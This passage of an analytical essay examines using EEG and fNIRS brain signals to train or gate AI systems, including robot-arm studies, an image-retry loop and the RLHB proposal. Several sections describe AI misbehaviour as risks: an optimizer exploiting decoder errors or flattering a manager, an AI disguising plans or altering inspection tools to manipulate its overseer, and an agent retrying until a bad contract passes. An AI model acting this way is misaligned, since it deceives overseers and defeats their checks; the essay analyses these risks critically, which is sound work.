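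Vukelić and colleagues also ran the most useful test of what a brain link adds over a button. Three people wore an EEG cap, and three others pressed "y" for a correct movement and "n" for an incorrect one. Those with caps first watched 400 movements, half of them wrong, so that the decoder could learn their responses. Then everyone watched the arm move at random while a model learned to predict which actions would get positive feedback. In the last stage, the arm learned the task from a sparse reward without further human feedback, and the model guided its early exploration.

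The brain signals sped up learning, and the arm did about as well as it did with the keyboard. With three people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. But if the two methods are equal, the cap adds convenience and no new information about what people want. It probably provides less information than the keyboard. When half the movements are errors, a reliable key press conveys one bit, while a decoder that is right 75% of the time conveys about 0.19 bits, so it would take at least five brain responses to match one key press.

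The cap may still suit people who cannot press keys, or tasks that call for thousands of ratings. But watching takes some effort. In both experiments, Vukelić and colleagues asked participants to try to blink and move their eyes only during breaks.

The volunteers also had no opinion of their own to contribute. Before each movement, the software calculated the shortest safe path and showed the correct direction as a green arrow. The volunteers only had to notice whether the arm followed the arrow, which was information the software already had. The experiment therefore transferred no human value that the software lacked, although the design is a sensible way to test a decoder because the researchers need to know the right answers.

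### A robot arm that nobody watched

Kim, Shin and Lee at Korea University tried a harder task in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025). A simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal, past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. In the first of two studies, they compared a sparse reward, a dense reward written by hand, and the sparse reward plus decoded brain signals. They trained each version for 150,000 steps from each of five random starting points. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 0% of the time with the sparse reward alone, 39% with the added brain signals and 54% with the dense reward.

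The brain signals came from an older experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, which recorded the EEG of people watching a humanoid robot that sometimes did the wrong thing. The Korean group used data from 12 of those participants. For each one, it trained a small neural network on the other 11, so the decoder was always tested on a person whose data it had not been trained on. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%.

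Later that year, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings with a similar arm, trained it for 250,000 steps and varied α.

| Reward | Mean success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| With brain signals, α = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
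| α = 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The averages suggest that a moderate weight helps and a heavy one hurts, but the standard deviations, which measure how far results scatter around the average, make this much less certain. A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so one with a mean of 0.37 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.48. The reported 0.45 is close to that limit, which happens only when most results are near 0 or near 1. The arm therefore almost always failed in most evaluations and almost always succeeded in some, rather than succeeding about a third of the time in each.

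When results are this scattered, it takes many training runs to establish a difference. The uncertainty (standard error) of the difference between the sparse reward and α = 0.3 is √((0.38² + 0.45²)/*n*), or about 0.59/√*n*, where *n* is the number of independent runs behind each average. With five runs each, it would be 0.26, larger than the improvement of 0.15. For the improvement to be twice its uncertainty, a common rough standard, each average would need about 62 runs.

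The paper does not give the number of training runs behind these averages. In a separate comparison at α = 0.3, Kim and colleagues trained the arm five times for each of the 12 participants, and it learned faster than with the sparse reward for nearly all of them. This supports their conclusion, but α = 0.3 was the best of five settings, and the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is. The July result is harder to attribute to chance, because there the arm with a sparse reward never succeeded in the last third of training.

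The two studies also point to different weights for the brain signal. In the July study, 0.7 was the best of three settings, while in the later study 0.5 was already worse than no brain signal. Their tasks and training lengths differed, so both results could be right. If so, designers would have to find the right weight for each set-up by checking which one produces the most successes, which requires already knowing what counts as success.

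A more basic problem is that nobody watched this arm. The participants had watched a different robot years earlier, and the researchers replayed their brain activity while the simulation ran. Neither paper explains how they matched a recording to a particular movement of the arm. If they simply played the recordings in order, the signals were unrelated to the arm's movements, and any benefit came from something other than human judgement. If they paired "error" recordings with bad movements, some rule in the software had already decided which movements were bad, and the brain data only passed on those decisions with some mistakes added.

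The researchers could have tested for the first possibility by training another arm on the same recordings in shuffled order, but do not report doing so. Their results do suggest that a robot can learn from a reward about as noisy as an EEG decoder's. Live experiments are needed to find out whether it can learn what a person wants this way.

### Blood oxygen as a slower signal

A group at Tufts University uses fNIRS, the light-based method, with sensors on the forehead. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When people were only watching, the agent usually performed well but sometimes switched to performing badly. The researchers trained decoders to tell from the brain signal how well the agent was doing.

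They scored the decoders with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of cases a decoder catches with the share of its detections that are correct. The decoders averaged 0.67 at telling good performance from bad (guessing would score 0.50) and 0.46 at telling apart good, mediocre and terrible performance (guessing would score 0.33). On people whose data they had not been trained on, scores on the two-way task fell to between 0.44 and 0.54, which is about chance. Training on a fifth of a new person's data raised them to between 0.52 and 0.57. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that most decoders also performed poorly when transferred from one task to another.

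Blood oxygen takes 5 to 7 seconds to respond, so fNIRS can show that the last few seconds went badly, but it can't easily identify which step was at fault. Boredom may also have weakened the signal, as participants described watching the lunar lander and Flappy Bird as boring. That is a bad sign for a method whose main attraction is that people only have to watch.

In July 2026 the group used such recordings to train a simulated arm. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, took data from 21 people and applied the decoder's output at three points in the learning algorithm:

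- The *reward* is the score for a step. Adjusting it made little or no difference.
- The *value estimate* is the algorithm's forecast of how much reward will eventually follow from an action. Adjusting it helped most.
- The *replay priority* determines how often the algorithm goes back to a stored step to learn from it again. Adjusting it helped modestly.

For the hospital's purchasing agent, these would be the score for one order, the predicted outcome of buying from that supplier, and how often the agent restudies the old order.

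The reward made surprisingly little difference given the Korean results, possibly because the Tufts algorithm could already cope with sparse rewards. When the arm puts a block in the wrong place, the algorithm also treats the attempt as a successful delivery to that place, so it learns something from every failure. Raising the value estimate worked better, perhaps because it affects the choice of action most directly. But a value estimate is a forecast of everything that will follow from an action, whereas the people in the experiment had reacted only to the last few seconds.

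Santaniello and colleagues also ran a check that the Korean studies lack. They randomly flipped some of the decoder's outputs, and the benefit shrank as they flipped more. This is good evidence that the benefit came from information in the signal. However, the decoder had learned to predict how closely the agent's action matched those of near-optimal policies, which the researchers acknowledge may differ from what the participant thought of the action. They did not compare their agent with one that received the same performance labels directly rather than through a participant's brain signals.

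Adding brain data stopped improving the arm's learning once the arm succeeded in more than about 20% of attempts. In all these experiments the person teaches a robot that is still a beginner, but a merger meant to keep advanced AI safe would need the human contribution to matter most when the AI is already capable.

### What a quick reaction can express

The decoder that Vukelić and colleagues used analyzed brain activity from 200 to 800 milliseconds after a movement. That is enough time for a person to notice that something looks wrong, but not to work out what the movement will lead to next month.

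If the hospital's purchasing manager put her EEG cap back on and saw the agent order 100,000 boxes of gloves instead of 1,000, her brain would probably produce a strong error signal. It would produce none if the agent agreed to a contract that doubles in price after a year and she missed the clause on page nine. She might be furious when the bill arrives, but her reaction would coincide with whatever the agent was doing that day.

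Surprise also doesn't always mean disapproval. Fava, Villani and Sabattini, in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, describe ErrPs as signals that a person generates on perceiving an unexpected action. The manager might be startled when the agent finds an excellent new supplier, and she might stop reacting to a bad habit once she expects it. An agent that learned only from her surprise would become predictable, which people only sometimes want from a machine. Some researchers instead decode satisfaction with a finished result, which avoids confusing surprise with disapproval but still misses consequences that the person can't see.

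In an experiment that comes closer to checking an AI's reasons, Kim, Maurus and colleagues had a simulated robot state what it intended to do and then point at an object. The person judged whether the gesture matched the statement, and the researchers expected an error signal when it did not. This could be a useful check on an AI that explains its plans, as long as the person can observe both the explanation and the action. If the AI does what it said but leaves out its reason, the person has no mismatch to notice.

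### Approval-directed agents

An approval-directed agent takes the actions its overseer would approve of. When ordering for a hospital, an agent with the goal of saving money chooses the order that will cost least in the long run, while an approval-directed agent chooses the one the manager would rate highest if she considered it. This approach is attractive because the agent shouldn't carry out a clever plan that its overseer would hate. It also has no reason to disable its off switch, since she would disapprove of that too.

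The model that Vukelić and colleagues trained in their second stage is a tiny agent of this kind. It estimated the probability of positive feedback for each of six possible movements and favoured the movement with the highest probability. The Korean arms instead learned to collect as much total reward as possible over a whole attempt, so they would accept an error signal now in exchange for more reward later. A much more capable agent trained that way would have a reason to influence the person, or to fool the decoder, whenever doing so raised the total reward.

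Replacing a person's considered approval with an error-related potential (ErrP) removes much of the protection that approval provides. The agent would avoid whatever looks wrong to the observer in the first second, but a harmful plan made of ordinary-looking steps would get through.

niplav's hope that a connected overseer could follow an AI's reasoning as it happens was about agents of this kind. Approving the reasoning as well as the actions would be a real improvement, because a plan to lock the hospital into a bad contract would appear in the agent's reasoning long before the bill arrived.

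But EEG and fNIRS only record brain activity, so the overseer would still have to read the AI's reasoning on a screen. A cap could register her doubts before she could press a button, but it wouldn't help her read faster or understand more. If the AI disguised a bad plan as innocent reasoning, nothing in it would startle her. niplav adds that an AI that knew enough about psychology and the tools used to inspect it could manipulate the overseer by changing what those tools display, for example to make the AI appear to be suffering.

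For an AI that makes unintentional mistakes, a more modest approach would be to ask the manager to recheck any order that produced an error signal, instead of turning her signals into rewards. With the decoder from the table, she would recheck 300 orders out of 1,000 and catch 75 of the 100 errors that her brain had registered but she had let through. Most of the rechecks would find no error, but each would take only a minute or so, and a false alarm would not teach the AI anything wrong.

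## Image generators that retry when the brain shows dissatisfaction

An AI system can use a person's brain signals without being trained on them, as when a manager is asked to recheck the orders that startled her. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues built a similar system for image generators, called the Brain-LLM interface. It estimates from EEG whether a user is satisfied with a picture. If not, an AI rewrites the prompt (the written description of the picture) and the system tries again. The image generator never changes, and the person supplies values while the AI runs, as one yes or no per picture.

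### How the loop works

1. The generator makes a picture from a prompt, such as one asking for seven ice cubes and three coins.
2. The user looks at it while an EEG cap records.
3. A decoder estimates the probability that the user is satisfied. If it is at least 0.5, the system accepts the picture and stops.
4. Otherwise a vision-language model, an AI that handles both pictures and text, looks for defects in the picture and rewrites the prompt to fix them. The loop returns to step 1, for up to five rewrites.

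The system can detect from the EEG that something is wrong, but not what. If the user wanted seven ice cubes and the picture shows six, the vision-language model has to identify the error. It can do this because it has both the picture and a description of what the user wanted.

To train the decoder, Zhang and colleagues recorded 10 healthy participants, who each rated pictures in 130 trials. They used 59 channels to record the brain and another five for the eyes and heart, and excluded trials with inconsistent ratings. The best decoder, a model already trained on large EEG datasets, was right 80.68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much simpler method reached 77.85%. Accuracy was above chance for every participant, but the decoder still needs calibrating to each user.

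Zhang and colleagues checked whether the decoder was merely detecting that someone was about to press a button. Accuracy peaked between two seconds and one second before the press and fell as the press approached. Leaving out the electrodes over the movement areas reduced accuracy the least, while leaving out the frontal ones cut it to 75.88%. These results make button-pressing an unlikely explanation. Frowns and eye movements are harder to rule out, because frontal electrodes pick those up too.

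With GPT-4o Image, OpenAI's generator, users were satisfied with 64.76% of first pictures and 92.38% of final ones. Five participants made these judgements by hand, so the decoder was not used to evaluate its own results. The figures are hard to reconcile with an appendix that gives success rates of only around 70–75% for the strongest generators on what appear to be the same prompts.

### What an 81% accurate gate can do

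Zhang and colleagues compare the final picture only with the first. They report no runs in which the user pressed a button instead, the system accepted pictures at random, or the system always rewrote the prompt, so we have to estimate what the brain signal contributed.

Suppose rewriting has no effect, so every new picture has the same 64.76% chance of satisfying the user as the first. Suppose also that the decoder is right 80.68% of the time about both good and bad pictures, and that its mistakes on one picture are unrelated to those on the next. Out of 1,000 first pictures, 648 would satisfy the user and 352 would not. The decoder would accept 523 of the good pictures and, by mistake, 68 of the bad ones, so 88% of the 591 accepted pictures would be good.

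In general, if *p* is the chance that a picture is good and *a* is the decoder's accuracy, the share of accepted pictures that are good is:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

The other 409 pictures each lead to another attempt. Since the odds are the same each time, 88% of the pictures accepted later are also good. About 1% of trials would use up all five rewrites and end with the last picture, which barely changes the result.

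The gate alone could therefore explain most of the rise from 65% to 92%. The last column below shows the same calculation for all seven generators in the study.

| Generator | Satisfied with first picture | Satisfied after the loop | Predicted from the gate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 27.6% | 10% |
| Wanx-v1 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 19% |
| Wan2.2-t2i-flash | 33.3% | 65.2% | 65% |
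| Qwen-image-plus | 39.0% | 80.5% | 71% |
| Doubao-seedream-3-0 | 55.2% | 92.4% | 83% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.1% | 95.2% | 85% |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.8% | 92.4% | 88% |

The prediction is about right for Wanx-v1 and Wan2.2. The other five generators did 4 to 18 percentage points better than the gate alone would allow, presumably because the rewritten prompts were better than the originals.

### Whether rewriting could explain it without the brain

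This calculation assumes that all of the improvement comes from the brain signal. If new pictures were no better than old ones, a system that ignored the EEG and always tried again would stay at 65%. But if rewritten prompts produced satisfying pictures 92% of the time, the same system would reach 92%.

The reported figures suggest that rewriting worked very well. At the decoder's 19% error rate, 68 of the 1,000 trials would end immediately with a bad picture, so GPT-4o Image could not succeed in more than 93.2% of trials, however good the later pictures were. To reach its reported 92.4%, about 98% of the trials that continued must have ended well. For Doubao-seedream-4-0, the same limit is 91.9%, but the reported success rate is higher. The decoder may have caught bad pictures better in the loop than in the tests, the users may have become more generous, or the result may be partly luck.

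*Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models* (Khan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar loop with no human in it. GPT-4o compared each picture with the prompt and rewrote the prompt, always for three rounds. Pictures matched their prompts better across several generators, and further rounds added little. The EEG study needed a control that rewrote the prompt every time, and this experiment comes close to one, though it used different prompts and judges.

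*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) compared correcting an image with making several independent attempts, using the same amount of computing for each method. An AI critic proposed the corrections and an image editor applied them, while another AI check picked the best of the independent attempts. On prompts that combined seven concepts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 got everything right 51.3% of the time with 12 independent attempts and 61.9% with corrections.

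The first of those figures is also evidence that retries are not independent draws. If they were, a generator with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would produce at least one correct picture in 12 attempts 93% of the time. The AI that picked the best picture may have missed some correct ones, but the generator probably also fails on some prompts nearly every time. In the extreme case, where 65% of prompts always work and 35% never do, repeating the same prompt would achieve nothing, even with a perfect gate.

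Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady improvement over five rounds shows EEG guiding the system rather than merely restarting it. But an AI that fixed one more defect each round would produce the same improvement without EEG. They could test this by running the loop with a random gate that rejects as many pictures as the decoder does. Any advantage of the decoder over the random gate would come from the brain signal.

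### A brain signal compared with a button

A button works better than the decoder for anyone who can press one. Under the assumptions of the first calculation, a button that is right 99% of the time would give about 99% satisfactory pictures, compared with 88% for the decoder.

The participants in the EEG study did press a button. Zhang and colleagues used the timing of each press to select the EEG for analysis, taking the recording from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before it. The decoder could therefore have given its answer at most about 0.3 seconds before the participant gave a more reliable one by pressing the button.

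The difference matters more when the AI keeps trying. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent submits five versions of a bad contract, and a decoder with a 19% error rate judges the manager's reaction to each. If the errors are independent, the decoder has a 66% chance of accepting at least one version. With a button that is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is 5%. The agent isn't trained on her brain signals, so it can't learn from them how to fool the decoder, but it may be able to get a bad contract accepted just by retrying.

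At least for features that anybody can recognise, a brain signal can still save effort, as with the error signals used to train robots. *Brain-Supervised Image Editing* (Davis, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2022) compared brain signals directly with manual labels. Thirty people looked for a feature such as "old" or "smiling" in artificial faces while EEG recorded their responses. An image model trained on these responses edited new faces about as well as one trained on manual labels. Davis and colleagues say the brain method also collected the labels much faster.

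### Using the brain signal to choose a direction

EEG might contain much more than a yes or no. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie et al., 2026) uses EEG to steer the content of generated pictures. The program compares the EEG response to each picture with a target response, then makes new pictures from the ones that scored best. This gives the brain a larger role than in the Brain-LLM interface, where another AI decides what to change.

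Li and colleagues had ten participants memorise a target picture and then look at the program's attempts to match it. The program used their EEG as live feedback. Participants also rated how similar each attempt was to the target, and these ratings, which the researchers used only to evaluate the results, rose over ten rounds. When the researchers tested whether the EEG scores matched the ratings, they left out four participants because of poor recordings but gave no numerical cutoff for "poor". They also note that quite different pictures can produce similar EEG responses, so a program could match the target response with the wrong picture.

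A separate task aimed to make people feel happier, and the program used the participants' own ratings instead of EEG. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). This shows that the same program can run on ratings alone, but the two tasks had different goals, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of feedback works better.

### People who cannot press a button

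People who cannot speak or move, such as those with late-stage ALS, have the most to gain now, and Zhang and colleagues name them as the intended users. For someone with no other way to answer, a yes or no that is 81% accurate is far better than none. If the decoder's mistakes were independent, having the user look at each picture three times and taking the majority answer would raise accuracy to about 90%.

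The study has not yet shown that the method works for paralysed people, because all its participants were healthy. Their button presses marked the moment of judgement. Without these from a paralysed user, the system would have to find the right two seconds of brain activity. Calibration would also be difficult, because it needs examples of pictures the user liked and disliked, and the user has trouble saying which is which. Someone who can still move their eyes could label these examples with an eye tracker, but could then also use it to accept or reject the generated pictures.

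### Preferences that people cannot report

To be useful to everyone else, the brain signal would have to reveal something that a button press doesn't. The Brain-LLM experiment was poorly suited to finding this. Its decoder learned to reproduce people's ratings, so whenever the two disagreed, the researchers counted the decoder as wrong. By excluding inconsistent ratings, they also removed some of the trials in which people may not have known what they wanted. Many of the prompts also had a correct answer, such as the number of ice cubes, so judging the images didn't require knowing a user's hidden preferences.

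Personal taste is a better subject. In the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, 30 volunteers looked at artificial portraits and paid attention to the faces they found attractive, without pressing anything. A program learned from their EEG to generate new faces meant to appeal to each person. A vision-language model would have no written description to check these faces against. But the volunteers could have said which faces they liked, so even a perfect result would not show that the EEG contained more information about their taste than they could have reported.

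A stronger test would have people rate pictures while wearing the cap and, a month later, choose one to hang on the wall. If the decoder predicted the choice better than the ratings did, particularly where the two had disagreed, the brain signal would have captured something that people failed to report. The decoder should also beat an AI that predicts the choice from the person's past choices, since such an AI needs no cap.

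*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* recorded EEG from 21 people while they compared pairs of AI answers about images. The recordings predicted their preferences better than random noise did. But adding the recordings to reward models, which are AI models trained to predict which answers people prefer, did not improve on the reward models alone.

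## Reading a person's values from the brain

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), Donoso also proposes adding brain recordings to reward models, but to train chatbots and other general-purpose AI. His method, "reinforcement learning from human brain" (RLHB), extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a chatbot to people's preferences. In RLHF, people rate or compare the chatbot's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Donoso thinks ratings capture only part of what people value, and hopes to capture more of it by recording their brains while they rate.

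Donoso wants to find out what people value and make it part of the AI's goal, which is more ambitious than training robot arms on error signals.

### How Donoso's method would work

Donoso would record several brain regions that neuroscientists associate with valuing things:

| Region | What Donoso hopes to read from it |
|---|---|
| Ventral striatum, deep in the brain | The reward a person expects |
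| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low down behind the forehead | How much she values what she is considering, and how confident she is |
| Orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eyes | The size of a reward and what she would pay for it |
| Amygdala | Whether something is emotionally striking |
| Insula | Bodily feelings and emotions |

An fMRI scanner can reach all of these, but the people rating the answers would have to lie still inside it. An EEG cap would add little to the cost of a rating session, but it mainly picks up activity in the brain's outer layer. Donoso suggests that software might one day predict the scanner's signal from the cap's. That might make the cap's signal easier to interpret, but it could not recover a reaction that the cap did not pick up.

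The most cautious way to use the recordings in training is to weight each rating by the rater's confidence, so that a rating counts for less if her brain activity suggests she was unsure. Her rating would still determine whether the answer counted as good. Signs of surprise could help developers choose which answers people should examine, and signs of distress could count against an answer. Developers could also train the reward model to predict brain signals along with ratings, which Donoso thinks might make it more robust.

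The most direct use is to add the brain signal to the reward. In Donoso's formula, the score for an answer is:

score = *r* + α*B* − β log(π / π_ref)

- *r* is the reward model's score, based on people's ratings.
- *B* is a single number derived from activity in the valuation regions, and α is its weight.
- π is the probability that the chatbot now gives this answer, and π_ref is the probability that it would have done so before this stage of training. The last term therefore penalises the chatbot for drifting far from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty.

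Training adjusts the chatbot to raise its average score. Suppose a hospital manager asks which glove supplier to use, and the chatbot has two possible answers, one with *r* = 1.0 and *B* = 0.2 and the other with *r* = 0.9 and *B* = 0.6. If α is 0.5 and the penalties are equal, the first scores 1.1 and the second 1.2, so training favours the second answer even though the ratings favoured the first. α thus determines how often the brain signal overrides people's ratings. Donoso intends the signal to complement ratings, but he gives no rule for which to trust when they conflict.

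A chatbot in training produces far more answers than anyone could read in a scanner. Donoso would therefore train another model to predict *B* for answers that nobody has seen, just as the reward model predicts ratings. Most of the time, the chatbot would be learning from predicted brain reactions rather than recorded ones. The recording sessions would also end before anyone used the finished chatbot, so its users would not be merged with it in any ordinary sense.

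Nobody has tested RLHB, and Donoso presents it as a theoretical framework that still needs experiments. As possible early evidence, he cites the experiment in which EEG signals triggered a retry by an image generator. The *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* recordings were a closer test, and they did not improve reward models. Donoso also suggests that AI developers should perhaps build brain-imaging facilities alongside data centres. He works for Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

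### Whether the brain stores values

Reading values would be easiest if the brain scored everything on one scale, because a decoder could then compare a holiday with a pay rise by comparing two numbers. Neuroscientists call such a scale a common currency, and there is considerable evidence for it. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which is critical of the idea, lists studies in which activity in the vmPFC, OFC and striatum reflected the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one, activity in part of the vmPFC and OFC tracked the rate at which people traded money against attractive faces. Electrical stimulation has also causally linked values in the OFC to choices, according to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*.

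But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that damaging or switching off the OFC has had conflicting effects on choices in different experiments. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* that simple choices based on directly experienced values don't require the OFC.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally makes choices by comparing options on a common scale of value. They accept that activity in regions such as the orbitofrontal cortex correlates with what people and animals prefer. But attention, surprise and the vigour of a planned movement also correlate with preference, so the activity may reflect any of those instead of value.

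The signals also depend on the alternatives. In one experiment, neurons in the OFC responded weakly to option B when it was paired with a better option A, and strongly when it was paired with a worse option C. A decoder reading these neurons could detect that B was the better of two options, but not how good B was. If it gave one order from the hospital's purchasing agent a high score on Monday and another a low score on Tuesday, the reason might only be that Monday's alternatives were worse.

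Hayden and Niv also argue that people can choose without calculating any overall value. Someone might compare two flats by rent, and look at the area only if the rents are close. A person who follows such rules can consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores could reproduce that pattern. Different ways of asking about preferences also give different answers, which led the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic to propose that people construct their preferences when asked.

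People may also learn what to do without learning what it is worth. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, Palminteri and colleagues (2015) taught people which of two options brought rewards more often and which of another two brought punishments less often. Later, people chose between the option that brought rewards less often and the one that brought punishments less often. They tended to choose the second, although it could only hurt them. They seem to have learned to pick it during training and kept doing so.

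Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies to these arguments. An algorithm that learns actions without storing their values still uses rewards to determine which actions to strengthen. On this view, a common currency operates during learning but need not be present at the moment of choice. Sripada concedes that a person following a rule of thumb doesn't choose directly by value, but argues that people use value to decide which rule to follow.

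Sripada also explains why the other available options affect a choice. Suppose employers like two job candidates equally, one for her personality and the other for his work ethic. When a third candidate with a personality similar to the first's applies, the first loses support and the second keeps his. Sripada thinks this happens because employers compare candidates on one quality at a time and add up the results, so the two similar candidates share the advantage on personality. This can happen even if employers value all the qualities on a single scale.

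Sripada calls the evidence contested, but even if his version of the common currency is right, it would be hard to use as an AI's goal. If the brain uses value during learning, that value may be absent when the person considers an option. If value helps her choose a rule of thumb, a decoder might measure how useful the rule is but nothing about the outcome. And if she adds up comparisons as her attention moves, the reading depends on what she happened to think about.

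The dispute matters less for RLHB than for a plan to find a person's existing values and copy them. Hayden and Niv allow that the brain can perhaps calculate values when it needs to, and someone evaluating an answer may be doing that. A signal that predicts her verdict could be useful even if she formed the verdict on the spot. But the signal, like her rating, would depend on how the question was asked.

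Even if the brain stores values, niplav's doubt that it separates ends from means and habits would still apply. The hospital's purchasing manager might respond positively to a low price because savings pay for nurses, and to a familiar supplier because she always uses it. A decoder could detect the same positive response in both cases. If an AI took low prices as its final goal, it would keep cutting costs even after the savings stopped paying for nurses. To learn the difference, the AI would have to ask the manager, who could explain it in a sentence.

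### Linking a signal to a feeling

Before any of these signals can serve as a reward, researchers have to work out what they mean, which Robert Long called "grounding" the signal in an actual sentiment. They could do this as they would for satisfaction, by showing a person things and using her reports of how disgusting, funny or embarrassing she finds them.

In the discussion of Long's post, the researcher Steven Byrnes suggested decoding many reactions at once. An answer might score 4 out of 10 for approval, 7 for funniness, 6 for how much it makes the reader cringe and 1 for disgust. Byrnes thinks these reactions are all present in the brain, but nobody can introspect on fifteen of them at once. Decoding them together offers a clearer advantage over a keyboard than most proposals do. A person could type fifteen ratings for each answer, but it would be slow, and her later ratings might describe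 a reaction that had already faded.

Byrnes was cautious about the idea. Some of the relevant regions are deep in the brain, and he wondered whether skin conductance or tiny facial expressions might work better. He had no view on whether fifteen scores would do more for alignment than one.

Grounding also becomes less reliable outside the situations used for calibration. If researchers calibrate a decoder for disgust with pictures of rotten food, it may not detect disgust at a dishonest contract. Knowing which brain region is active is not enough to identify disgust, because regions such as the insula take part in many emotions. To check the decoder, researchers would also have to show the person dishonest contracts and ask what she felt.

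Moreover, fifteen scores don't specify a goal. An AI also needs weights for trading them off against each other, and those weights are themselves values that someone has to supply. They also vary with context. For example, how much embarrassment a good joke is worth differs between a birthday card and a letter to a bereaved family.

Donoso wants to weight ratings by confidence, but estimating confidence may not require a brain recording. Hayden and Niv note that people often take longer to choose between similar options. A computer can therefore use the time before a click to estimate how close the decision was. Recording brain signals for this purpose would be worthwhile only if they improved on that estimate.

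### Momentary reward and considered values

*Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of what happens after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, distinguishes between the value signals that occur when a person receives or consumes a reward, when she anticipates one, and when she makes a choice. A decoder trained on one kind of signal could mislead an AI that needed another, since someone may look forward to a meal and choose it but then not enjoy it.

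Any of these signals may differ from the person's considered values, meaning what she would endorse after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them. A dieter may respond strongly to a slice of cake and still be glad nobody served her any. Donoso himself cites evidence that activity in the vmPFC changes with how much self-control a person exerts. A decoder might therefore give the cake a high score in the evening, when she is tired, and a low one the next morning.

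Donoso sees it as an advantage that some of these signals are automatic, which he says gives them "a degree of objectivity and immediacy". They may well be harder to fake than ratings. But people often have good reasons to overrule an automatic reaction. Suppose a rater compares two job applications, feels slightly uneasy about a foreign name, recognises this as prejudice and rates both applicants fairly. If the brain signal counts as extra reward, RLHB could put the prejudice back. Her rating reflected her values more accurately than the signal did, because she had time to correct for her first reaction.

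A recording also can't contain a judgement that the person has not yet made. If she has never considered whether the hospital should buy from a firm with poor working conditions, the AI can't read her judgement from her response to the firm's name. She would have to learn about the conditions, think, and perhaps argue with colleagues. She could wear a recording cap throughout, but it would be simpler to tell the AI her conclusion.

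### What a strong optimizer does to a decoder

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent searches for the proposal that gets the highest score from a decoder, which estimates the manager's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The decoder was accurate on several hundred ordinary orders. Among all the proposals the agent could write, suppose that:

- one in 1,000 is excellent, and the decoder gives it 9;
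- one in a million is bad but happens to trigger the decoder, which gives it 10;
- the rest are mediocre and score 5.

The agent draws proposals at random and submits the one with the highest score.

| Proposals considered | Chance of submitting an excellent one | Chance of submitting a bad one that triggers the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 63% |
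| 10,000,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

More searching helps at first, because the agent finds excellent proposals. Beyond some point it leads to worse choices, because the agent also finds the rare bad proposals that the decoder mistakenly scores above the good ones, and picks those instead. A test on a few hundred orders would almost certainly miss the problem. The agent only has to pick the highest score for this to happen, even if it isn't hostile to the manager and doesn't know that it is exploiting a mistake.

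Some of these proposals would really please the manager, but for the wrong reason. The agent might praise her judgement at the top of a bad contract, and a better brain scanner would not help, because the decoder would already be detecting her pleasure correctly. Other proposals would exploit errors in the model that predicts her reaction. RLHB uses such a model for answers that nobody has read, so a chatbot could find odd phrases that the model wrongly predicts people will love.

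The last term in Donoso's formula gives some protection, since it penalises answers that the original chatbot would rarely have given. Suppose β is 0.1 and the chatbot learns to almost always give an answer that it used to give one time in a million. The penalty is 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4. If triggering the predictor raises the rest of the score by more than 1.4 over an ordinary answer, the chatbot still scores higher by doing so. A larger β would prevent this but also limit what the chatbot could learn from people's ratings.

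The designers could also have the agent choose at random among all proposals that score at least 9, instead of always taking the top score. Then only about one in 1,000 of its choices would be a bad proposal that triggered the decoder, however long it searched. This would lose nothing in this example, because no good proposal scores above 9. In practice, the designers would have to guess the right threshold, and the random proposals would have to come from a process that wasn't already searching for the decoder's weaknesses.

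Another remedy is to show people the highest-scoring proposals, ask for their considered opinion, and retrain the decoder on the answers. This should remove mistakes as they turn up, provided people can recognise a bad proposal. But it also makes the decoder depend on people's own reports, which it was supposed to improve on.

### Whose values the AI would get

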